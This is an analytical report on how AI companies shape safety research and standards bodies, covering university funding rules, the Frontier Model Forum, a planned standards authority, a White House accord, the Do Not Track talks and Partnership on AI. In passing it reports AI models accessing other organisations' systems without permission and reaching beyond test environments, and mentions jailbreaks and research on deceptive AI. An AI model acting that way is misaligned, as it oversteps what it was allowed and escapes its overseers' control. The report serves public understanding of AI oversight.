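A university can refuse money that comes with unacceptable conditions, but it cannot make a company fund research that the company dislikes. Under Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (2016), the university must reject contracts that would stop it from disclosing the contract's existence, the general subject of the research or the results. It must normally be free to name the sponsor too, with exceptions for some anonymous donors.

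Sponsors can usually delay publication for up to 90 days to file patents or comment on a draft. Stanford does not allow this delay if it has reason to expect at the outset that the sponsor will try to suppress the paper or force substantive changes. A company that has supplied confidential information may ask for its removal but must identify the sentences that reveal it. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* (2021) similarly rejects terms that give sponsors "veto or censorship authority" and limits the total delay to 90 days.

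Even a short delay can matter. If a company replaces its main model every six months, a 90-day wait takes up about half the time in which a finding about that model is current. The company may also fix the fault during the wait, which is good for its customers but makes the published result less embarrassing.

These limits could conflict with the terms of a grant. The Alignment Project decides publication restrictions case by case, and two Stanford physicists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, lead one of its projects. If a funder wanted a six-month delay, Stanford would have to refuse unless its dean of research approved an exception. The dean can approve one if it is in the best interests of the research and the researchers can eventually publish. An exception could be useful for AI safety work whose results might help an attacker, since 90 days may be too short to remove the danger.

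Openness rules can also exclude universities from important work. Stanford treats a project as secret if it depends so heavily on confidential data that a team member without access could not participate fully. If a company let a professor study an unreleased model but did not let the students on the team see test data central to the study, Stanford would have to decline the project. The rule protects students from working on research they cannot fully understand or discuss, but the company may then do the study alone.

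None of these clauses controls which projects receive funding, so a university can protect a critical study only after someone has agreed to fund it.

### Computing power and model access

Academic freedom also helps researchers less when they cannot run their experiments. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that outsiders often struggle to do alignment research that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power. It recommended that independent teams pursue conceptual and theoretical work, among other things, and said that the companies have no special advantage in many kinds of research.

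This division of labour makes sense if each side does what it does best, but it leaves companies to do much of the research on their own newest models, where outside scrutiny would be most valuable. The Alignment Project's emphasis on theory fits the same division, but OpenAI did not cause that emphasis, because the institute published the agenda before OpenAI joined. Mathematicians and economists can work on many of these problems without a company's permission, so a theoretical agenda can help avoid dependence on companies as well as result from it.

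Grants can reduce the problem without removing it. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for using companies' models over the internet. At the launch, Transformer named AWS and Anthropic as the suppliers of computing. A researcher with a £450,000 grant and an experiment that needs £1 million of computing depends on whoever donates the difference, and that donor can in effect veto the experiment unless another supplier will step in. Researchers who rely on credits also cannot examine a model's internal workings, because they can only send it questions and read its answers.

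Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program* (2024) that companies often limit their offers of computing to certain types of researcher or research. Under NSF's programme, by contrast, Amazon could offer software and computing, but researchers did not have to accept them.

Publicly funded computing could give academics more freedom, but companies might still supply it. The original proposal for a National AI Research Resource was a US plan to give researchers access to computing and data. In the same interview, Myers West argued that it amounted to contracts with cloud companies, the largest of which are Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Even so, a government that buys computing can let researchers choose their own subjects, which a company that donates it may not do. Buying computing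 does not give researchers access to unreleased models, though.

### Does company involvement make research more relevant?

Companies know which faults appear when people use their systems. Without that knowledge, university researchers may study problems that matter little in practice. NSF told AIwire that partnerships bring real-world challenges to universities and help results reach the market. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* adds that companies can apply results faster when researchers base their questions on real data and systems. MIT has said that its earlier AI laboratory with IBM helped new faculty build research groups and pursue ambitious work.

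These accounts come from institutions that chose the partnerships and offer little evidence of what the same researchers would have done with other funding. Relevance also depends on whose problem the research is meant to solve. A method that makes a hiring algorithm fairer is useful to the company that sells it, but a rejected applicant or a regulator might care more about a study showing that the algorithm should not be sold.

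Much of the benefit comes from companies' data and knowledge rather than from their influence over the agenda, and researchers could in principle get the data and knowledge without giving companies that influence. Benkler proposes that governments insist that companies share data with publicly funded researchers. NSF's programme achieved part of this separation, since researchers could ask Amazon's staff for advice and ignore it. But the programme did not oblige Amazon to share any data, and a company with no such duty can ask for a say in the research before it agrees to do so.

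## Company-run forums and standards bodies

When companies run a body themselves, they supply its money, models and board, so its agenda depends on what rivals will agree to do together. A university, by contrast, can refuse a company's terms and look for other money. The largest AI companies have formed several jointly run groups. Six of them sit on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, and three of those six (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) are planning a separate standards authority. In September 2026, a different set of six companies signed a safety accord at the White House.

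### Inside the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's income of $3 million in the 2025 financial year is too small to pay for a large laboratory. Its *Annual Report* puts programmes at 55% to 61% of spending in 2024 and 2025. Even if the Forum spent all its 2025 revenue, its programmes cost at most about $1.8 million, roughly as much as three average grants from the Alignment Project. The staff, led by executive director Chris Meserole, mostly bring experts together and publish guidance.

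The Frontier Model Forum is overseen by a board of six company representatives. Four work in policy or global affairs, and the other two are a director of AI from Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. None has a job title in research. The Forum's public account of its governance doesn't include a voting rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether one company can block a project.

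Only companies that develop or deploy frontier models can join, but the Forum defines "frontier" loosely. A model counts if it outperforms all other models that have been widely used for at least 12 months. A company somewhat behind the leaders can therefore qualify, as the Forum intended.

In October 2023 the founding companies promised to bring in outside views. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* said the Forum would set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with a range of perspectives, to help guide its strategy and priorities. There is no public sign that it did. The annual report lists only the company directors, and in September 2026 the Forum's description of its governance still mentioned only the executive director and the operating board. An advisory board would have had no veto, but its members could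 have objected publicly when the companies ignored them.

The member companies did keep another promise from that announcement. They had begun work on a way to tell one another about dangerous flaws, and in March 2025 they signed an agreement to do so. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
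- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and the ability of models to act autonomously

Every member can gain from this exchange, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. The Forum's mandate also includes helping industry share information with governments, universities and campaign groups, but only the member companies signed the agreement. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026.

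### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has paid for some of the most specific research connected with the Forum. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. It measures whether an AI model could help someone solve problems in the laboratory. Regulators and academics can use the test as well as companies, and they could use it to show that a model is dangerous even if the model's developer helped fund the test.

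The companies and philanthropies announced the fund with just over $10 million in October 2023, and it later grew to $12 million. The average grant rose from about $333,000 in the first round to about $473,000 in the second. The two rounds left at most $2.8 million, before running costs, for what the Forum calls "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks.

The fund never fully separated AI companies from its grantmaking. Even when the Meridian Institute ran it, its advisory committee included experts from AI companies, independent experts and people with grantmaking experience. The Forum took over from Meridian in 2025 and awarded the second round of grants directly. Its account of that round does not mention such a committee.

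The first round paid for work on biological safety, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The second covered biological and cyber risks, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content, such as fake images and audio. These subjects do not suggest that the companies quickly narrowed the fund. Synthetic content is outside the Forum's main focus, so the new manager did not simply narrow the fund to match its own programme. But the fund concentrated on tests from the start. The founding companies had promised the White House in 2023 to help outsiders find flaws in their systems, and they presented the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

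### Do the workstreams show dilution?

The Frontier Model Forum organises its work into "workstreams", or continuing programmes on a subject. By June 2026 it had added one on nuclear risks to the four in its annual report. The Forum's stated focus also includes chemical and radiological threats, but neither has its own workstream.

| Subject | What the Forum does |
|---|---|
| Biological threats | Workstream with regular expert meetings and three briefs; grants for tests |
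| Cyberattacks and defence | Workstream; brief on using AI for defence |
| Protecting models from theft and tampering | Workstream; brief on companies' current practices |
| Nuclear threats | Workstream |
| Companies' frameworks for managing risk | Workstream with four briefs and four technical reports, one on outside assessments |
| AI systems that act against their developers' intentions | No workstream; some grants, and partial coverage in the information-sharing agreement |
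| Rankings of members' safety practices | None in the annual report |
| Joint limits on the pace of development or release | None in the annual report |

Most workstreams deal with dangers from outsiders, such as terrorists who misuse a model or spies who steal one. The missing subjects would draw more attention to the companies' own models and decisions. One would expect this pattern if members had removed whatever made them uncomfortable. The work on risk frameworks is a partial exception, because it concerns how companies should manage their own models and when outsiders should assess them.

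The briefs are also cautious. Four of the nine in the annual report have "preliminary" or "early" in their titles, and the brief on security describes how companies already protect their models. Describing current practice requires nothing new from the least willing member. But researchers in a new field also have good reasons to publish preliminary work. A draft that lost content after a company objected, or a proposed workstream that the board rejected, would be evidence of dilution, but there is no public record of either.

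Antitrust law could explain why there are no joint limits on releases. Rivals that agree to delay their products risk breaking US antitrust law, even if their aim is safety, so a trade association's lawyers might stop such a discussion before it became a proposal. Antitrust law does not explain why there is no workstream on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, since competitors can usually publish research together.

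Trade secrets could explain some of the vagueness. A detailed account of how a company protects its models would help thieves as well as rivals. In March 2025 the Forum suggested sorting the results of biological safety tests by whether they should be public, shared only with trusted experts or kept private. But the need for secrecy cannot explain why the Forum does not rank the safety frameworks that its members have already published.

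The companies may also study security together because they know how attackers behave on their systems. But if expertise were the reason, they should also study misbehaving models together, since they do much of the leading research on those too. They may prefer to keep that research to themselves because a model that does what users want is easier to sell. A shared test for biological risks gives no member a similar advantage over the others.

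The workstreams therefore look most like subjects on which the members do not compete. Choosing subjects this way could produce a narrow agenda without anyone using a veto. The Forum's founding scope is a weaker explanation for the narrow agenda, because its first aim in October 2023 was to advance AI safety research and minimise potential risks, which was broad enough to include every missing subject in the table.

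### The federal regulator that stalled

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body, a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times reported that he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers. FINRA gets much of its power from the government, since federal law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency oversees its rules.

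*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US government was already discussing such standards with AI companies. In August, officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the leading developers, but the order made little progress, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the planned body as a public-private organisation that would supervise model releases.

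Reports disagree about why the order stalled. Several concern a phone call between President Donald Trump and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the week of 17 August. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that Zuckerberg raised concerns about the regulator. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says he reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Trump made the call and Zuckerberg did not ask him to abandon the plan but wanted appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach.

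A later article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, led to two explanations in other outlets. Li (李), in the Chinese-language summary *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Stan wrote instead that the order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both may be right, since the executives' objections could have reduced that support. Officials also disagreed among themselves. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote in October that the president's AI task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

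The evidence is stronger for Meta's role than for Nvidia's. Zuckerberg's call came shortly before Hess reported the stall on 28 August, so the timing fits, but that does not show the call was decisive. Huang called warnings about AI "irresponsible" on 14 September, too late to have caused the stall. In August, Nvidia objected to a possible government ban on Chinese open models, but that was a separate policy. Neither executive had a formal veto, because an executive order needs only the president's signature. Any influence they had must have worked through Trump or his officials.

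Constantin reported that by early September the administration was considering either a FINRA-style body paid for by the companies it would oversee or a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin saw a pattern in which proposed binding reviews became voluntary after officials heard from the industry.

### Three companies go ahead

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing such a body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Li writes that the White House told the three to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. By 24 September they planned to go ahead without government oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

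In the plan Li describes, the authority would support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members of the group thought it might not have the resources to keep up.

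All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which already has a mandate to support standards. They still planned a new body, which suggests that they did not expect the Forum to do this job. One possible reason is that Meta, whose chief executive had doubts about a regulator, has a seat on the Forum's board. Other possible reasons are that the Forum's $3 million a year would not pay for large-scale testing, and that a trade association for AI companies would be an odd choice to police them. No report shows that the three proposed a stronger programme at the Forum and had it rejected.

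According to Li, the new authority's planners did not expect its first round of evaluations to include Meta either, or many developers of open models, which anyone can download. The authority would set the thresholds above which models need evaluation, so it could include these developers later if their models became capable enough. Its enforcement powers remained unclear, and without a law behind the authority, companies could decline to take part.

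### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on the three companies' plan, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which appears under SpaceX in later White House statements.

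Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated a draft before a White House lunch, while Huang helped gather support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Zuckerberg, who had doubted another proposal, set the agenda for this one. He described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Such an accord has to be acceptable to the least willing company. Microsoft and Amazon still did not sign, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch.

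Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
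4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

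Still, the accord covers a subject that has no workstream at the Forum. Under the accord, companies should make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. So four Forum members, including Meta, were willing to make a public commitment on misbehaving models once such incidents had become public. If any of them had once kept the subject off the Forum's agenda, that company may have since changed its position.

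The September text had no timetable. On 3 December the companies met the president's task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

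The commitment on board oversight is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, and the standards authority that was supposed to certify auditors may not open until after the deadline for hiring them.

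| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Main task | Guidance, research grants and shared warnings | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Safety controls inside each company |
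| Government's role | No seat on the board | No oversight planned | Task force agrees dates with the companies |
| Who checks the companies | No procedure in public documents | Outside testers and certified auditors; enforcement unclear | Auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its own board |
| Status in early December 2026 | Operating since 2023 | Planned launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | First deadline on 31 December |

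Hassabis proposed a central organisation to test models, whereas the accord relies on auditors whom the companies choose. This difference does not necessarily mean that his proposal was diluted, because the accord was a new text with a different author, and the December dates made it stricter than the version the companies signed. The two plans could also coexist. The reports on the standards authority predate the accord, so they do not show whether Google, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their plans after signing it.

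### What a small club gains and loses

A small club excludes holdouts so that they can't block an agreement, as Victor recommended for climate agreements. Suppose six AI companies each release four major models a year, and the longest pre-release tests they would accept are one, two, three, eight, eight and ten weeks. If all six must agree, they can require only one week of testing per model, or 24 weeks a year across 24 models. If the three most willing companies form a club, they can agree on eight weeks per model. Their 12 models then get 96 weeks of testing a year, four times the six-company total, but the other 12 models have no agreed test.

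The club is the better arrangement for learning how to find dangerous flaws, because its members can develop better methods and publish them for everyone. But if the aim of testing is to keep dangerous models away from the public, one badly tested model from outside the club may be enough to cause a disaster, and extra weeks spent testing the members' models will not prevent it. Small clubs therefore suit shared research better than release standards. The new authority's planned work is largely on standards, so the missing companies are a more serious problem for it than they would be for a research programme.

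Holdouts can also influence a club from outside. If they win customers by releasing their models sooner, members may cut their tests from eight weeks to four. The club would still do 48 weeks of testing, twice as much as under the agreement of all six, but the difference would have shrunk from 72 weeks to 24. A government or large customers could reduce this pressure by refusing to buy models that have not passed the club's tests. FINRA does not face this problem because brokers usually cannot avoid its rules by staying out.

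The six-company accord has wider coverage because it includes Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which are not part of the plan for the authority. It asks each company to build its own controls instead of submitting to a common tester. No developer from outside the United States has signed it, and neither has Microsoft or Amazon.

Excluded companies may also see the club's rules as directed against them. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. The concern has some basis in the plan, since three companies would control the body that decides which of their competitors' models need evaluation. The cost of certification could keep a small developer out of the market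 while barely affecting a large one. Li also quotes a sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

The planners seem to want leaders whom outsiders would trust. Li reports that the people being considered for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Well-known leaders from both parties might make the authority more credible. But if the three companies appoint them and pay for their work, they will have little protection in a dispute with those companies unless the charter also gives outsiders some control.

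## Bodies where companies and civil society decide together

Some bodies give campaign groups, universities and other outsiders a formal say in decisions. Because members of these mixed bodies often want opposite things, they rarely decide by simple majority, and many seek consensus instead. Companies are reluctant to join a body where campaigners can outvote them, and campaigners do not want to be associated with one that companies control.

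### What counts as an objection

Consensus usually requires less than unanimity. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, looks for substantial support and no formal objection, and members may abstain. European standards bodies look for general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues. Someone, usually the chair, decides whether an objection is serious, whether the group has answered it and whether to go ahead anyway, so an objection blocks a decision only if that person allows it to.

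A member that expects the chair to overrule it can still gain from delay. Suppose a company earns £2 million a year from a practice that a new standard would end, and spends £200,000 a year on the negotiations. Each extra year of talks is worth £1.8 million to the company. A charity that spends £50,000 a year on the same talks gains nothing until they finish, and may run out of money first.

Members can also reopen a definition, along with every decision that depended on it, or they can leave. Leaving removes an objector from the discussions, and the chair can overrule companies' objections to the text, but a voluntary standard achieves little if the companies it is meant to govern refuse to adopt it.

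### The Do Not Track group

In 2007, ten US consumer groups proposed a "Do Not Track" list for people who did not want advertisers to track them online. The idea became a signal that a browser sends to each website. Microsoft, Apple and Google had added it to their browsers by November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN.

A W3C working group first met in September 2011 to turn the signal into a standard. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) describes the two documents the group set out to write. One would define the signal, which was mostly a technical question. The other would specify what a website had to do when it received the signal, which would determine how much data advertisers lost.

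That second document depended entirely on the meaning of "tracking". For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed people on several sides of the dispute. Privacy advocates thought that collecting people's browsing data was itself wrong, while companies claimed a right to use the data for several purposes. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had called in March 2012 for a system that limited collection as well as targeted advertising.

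The group agreed that using data would not count as tracking if companies had removed enough identifying details, but members could not agree on how much was enough. Removing more lowered the risk to users but usually made the data less valuable. If tracking was defined narrowly enough, a company could obey every signal and change very little.

At a meeting near Boston in February 2013, members discussed a proposal that came from an advertising trade association. A company might record that someone had visited a newspaper's website, for example, but not which article they had read. The industry side then gave several reasons for keeping the full addresses anyway:

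| Reason for keeping full addresses | Period claimed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Security and fraud detection | Possibly years | Collect more only after finding a problem |
| Proof that advertisements appeared | Typically one year | The council behind this rule had waived it for privacy reasons when asked |
| Accounting and audits | Up to seven years | Two speakers from the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche explained the rules, but members still disagreed |

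Consumer advocates doubted the proposal would achieve much, because companies would keep the full addresses in the same database as their marketing records. None of the three arguments ended in agreement.

These claims took time to check, but that does not show that the companies made them to cause delay, since companies do have to detect fraud and pass audits. A better sign of obstruction would be a member who kept rejecting workarounds that met its stated need. Tene and Hughes do report deliberate "combat tactics", and found that each attempt to close an issue opened several more. After more than two years, the group's definition of "tracking" still depended on other unresolved questions, such as which kinds of tracking to permit.

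Peter Swire, who became co-chair in November 2012, proposed five criteria for the standard at the Boston meeting. One was a significant change from the status quo. Another was adoption, because the standard was expected to bring more benefit as more companies joined. Members raised little or no objection to either. A standard could meet both only if the companies preferred some large change to the status quo. If they expected no such standard to exist, they could agree to the criteria without giving anything up.

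### Who could live with failure

Advertisers could continue to track people if the talks failed, so their willingness to compromise depended on what they might face outside the talks. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an industry body, took part in a White House privacy event and promised to start work on browser signals immediately. It expected to have them working within nine months, but the talks were still going on when that time had passed.

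A browser maker could put more pressure on advertisers by acting alone. In early 2013 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, planned to block many of the cookies that advertisers use to recognise people. According to a press account that Consumer Watchdog reproduced, people in the advertising industry feared this would severely hurt small publishers. Such a threat makes failure to agree on a standard worse for the industry, which should widen the range of standards it would accept.

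Microsoft's intervention probably had the opposite effect. In May 2012 it announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. If 5% of people would turn the signal on themselves, and a browser with 30% of all users sent it automatically, the share of users covered would rise from 5% to about 34%, and advertisers would have far more to lose by obeying. The working group agreed in June that browsers should not send the signal by default. Tene and Hughes think Microsoft's decision may have been the "death knell" of an already stagnant process.

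By the summer of 2013 the group had two rival drafts, one from the DAA and its allies. The co-chairs invited comments and decided in July to continue with the other draft. The advertisers had no veto over the text, since the co-chairs weighed their objections and rejected them.

People on both sides left. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and prominent privacy advocate, resigned at the end of July. He had already told AdExchanger, in *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With 'Do Not Track'*, that he was "not very optimistic" about reaching consensus. Swire and the DAA had left by the autumn. W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum", but Swire was among those who doubted the effort, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*.

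The group lasted another five years. It published a near-final version of the rules for websites in 2016, as W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) records. In its last phase, it tried to show that the signal could help websites meet European rules on consent, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*. Jia (2019) announced its closure on 17 January 2019, because companies had not adopted the standard. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* adds that browser makers had shown no sign of planning to support it either.

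Officials disagreed about how to describe the failure. In a draft notice, Schunter, who chaired the group throughout, attributed it to too few W3C members being willing to implement the standard. Seltzer, a W3C official, suggested that too few websites had been willing. The distinction matters because most websites did not belong to W3C. Even if all the members had agreed, the group would still have needed the cooperation of companies that had never taken part.

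The advertisers were thus holdouts who could accept failure, and the chairs' decision against them did not change that. Tene and Hughes also consider a possible explanation besides incentives, that a body run by engineers was the wrong place for a political dispute among lawyers and lobbyists. They add that participation fees may have favoured richer organisations. They do not claim that one failed process proves all such processes must fail.

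### European standards for the AI Act

A standards body is in a different position when a law depends on its work. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, and companies that follow officially recognised standards are legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. A company that ignores the standards must still obey the law, so unlike the advertisers, it cannot escape its obligations by leaving the standards body.

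In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed the deadline. National standards bodies send experts, many from companies, to the committee and vote on finished drafts. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part and comment but cannot vote.

The delay had causes other than obstruction. The Commission had asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and volunteers did much of the work. The committee could not simply copy existing international standards, because these dealt largely with risks to an organisation, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. But delay could also suit a company that disliked the coming rules, since it could cite the missing standards as a reason to postpone the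 rules.

In October 2025 the boards that supervise the technical work of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft once it passed an enquiry, which combines public comment with a national vote. Normally a draft must also pass a second, formal vote. A draft on quality management went to enquiry at the end of that month, long after work on it had begun.

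The shortcut removes one opportunity for delay, but it also removes the final vote in which national bodies could reject a draft that editors had changed in response to comments from the enquiry. A small drafting group also favours large companies, which can spare an expert at short notice more easily than consumer groups can. Neither drawback justifies keeping every step, but both mainly affect the participants with the fewest resources.

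### How Partnership on AI approves its work

Partnership on AI, the mixed-membership charity, can publish without consensus. Its staff write reports with help from members, and nobody has to sign the result. About 30 to 40 members contributed to its report on the use of algorithms in US criminal courts, and Partnership on AI warned readers not to treat the report as the view of any particular member. This process makes it harder for one member to block a report, but it also means that no company has promised to follow what the report says.

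Partnership on AI's board had 18 directors until three left in August 2025, according to its *Our Team* page. Nine came from companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine came from organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Ford Foundation and the BBC. Partnership on AI replaced the three who left with two company directors and one non-company director, keeping the equal split its bylaws require. In 2026 a director from the BBC succeeded one from Apple as chair, Partnership on AI announced.

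If this board decides by simple majority, each half can block the other only if all its members vote together. That may be easier for companies in related businesses than for a broadcaster, a foundation and a civil liberties group. The directors do not decide the outcomes of individual projects, so companies are more likely to exert influence through the overall strategy or the budget.

Partnership on AI reports that companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropies 47%. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show how vulnerable the organisation is to losing that money. It ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. In 2024 it returned to surplus, with revenue of $9.0 million and spending of $8.4 million, and ended the year with net assets of $7.2 million.

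Applying the 2025 split to the 2024 accounts gives a rough idea of the companies' bargaining power. If all the companies stopped giving, the organisation would lose about $4.1 million a year, and its net assets would cover the loss for less than two years even if it could spend all of them. A joint threat to leave would therefore be serious. If the nine companies on the board supplied all the corporate money in equal shares, each would provide about 6% of revenue, so one company's threat to leave would carry little weight.

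Foundations can replace a single company's money. In May 2026, Partnership on AI announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations (Partnership on AI, 2026). The grant is about what each company would pay under that assumption. Under the rules, companies' main contributions are never earmarked, but companies can also support particular work separately. By March 2025, Partnership on AI had announced a fund with Microsoft to support a new group of AI experts.

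### An objection that changed a report

The report on criminal courts began with a dispute over a California law that expanded the use of algorithms to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018 the staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement about the law. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gives a critical account of what followed in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019).

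Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether and objected that the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. The staff kept their list of minimum requirements for using the tools but added that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detaining someone without an individual hearing. In the published version, Partnership on AI also noted that many of its civil society members had taken a clear public position of their own.

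The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the Partnership's staff "water down stuff we try to say". But in this case an objection from outside the industry made the text stronger, though not as strong as the objectors wanted. In Berlin, by contrast, objections mostly removed findings from the climate summary.

Ochigame thinks the concession was easy because none of the major member companies sold these tools. Facial recognition was a much larger market, in which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated. The Partnership was more cautious about facial recognition, as we would expect if commercial interests limited its positions. It published educational material on the subject but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. But two subjects are too few to establish a pattern, and members outside industry may also have disagreed about a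 ban.

### Access Now leaves

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined Partnership on AI in 2019. It wrote then that ethical principles could only be a first step, and that it also wanted governments to enforce existing safeguards and create new binding ones. It resigned in October 2020.

Access Now gave two main reasons in its resignation letter. The first was that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role", and that the Partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult campaigners systematically. The second was that members' views differed so much that the resulting publications were of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted to ban facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership's work ever to match that position.

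Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. As early evidence of progress, Lyons said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a challenge to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Lyons also said the Partnership had influenced how companies dealt with fairness and accountability, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

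The reply leaves the dispute over influence unresolved. A company can join a technical challenge without changing its products, and outsiders cannot check changes at unnamed companies. But Access Now had been a member for only about a year, which is little time to judge whether large companies have changed.

The resignation was a weak threat. Non-profit members bring credibility and expertise rather than large sums of money, and more than half of the Partnership's 100-plus members were non-profits or similar groups, so one departure could not remove much credibility. The Media Lab researchers had recognised this in 2018, when they urged Ito to leave the Partnership and Ochigame proposed that academic and non-profit members form a rival alliance, but the Media Lab stayed. A joint exit might have worked as a veto, but each organisation would have given up its access to the companies without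 knowing whether others would follow.

Other rights groups may have left more quietly. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but the 2025 annual report does not list them as partners. It still lists the ACLU and Article 19, which campaigns for free expression. It does not explain the changes, and organisations also leave such bodies because of cost or new priorities.

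### The Partnership's work in 2025 and 2026

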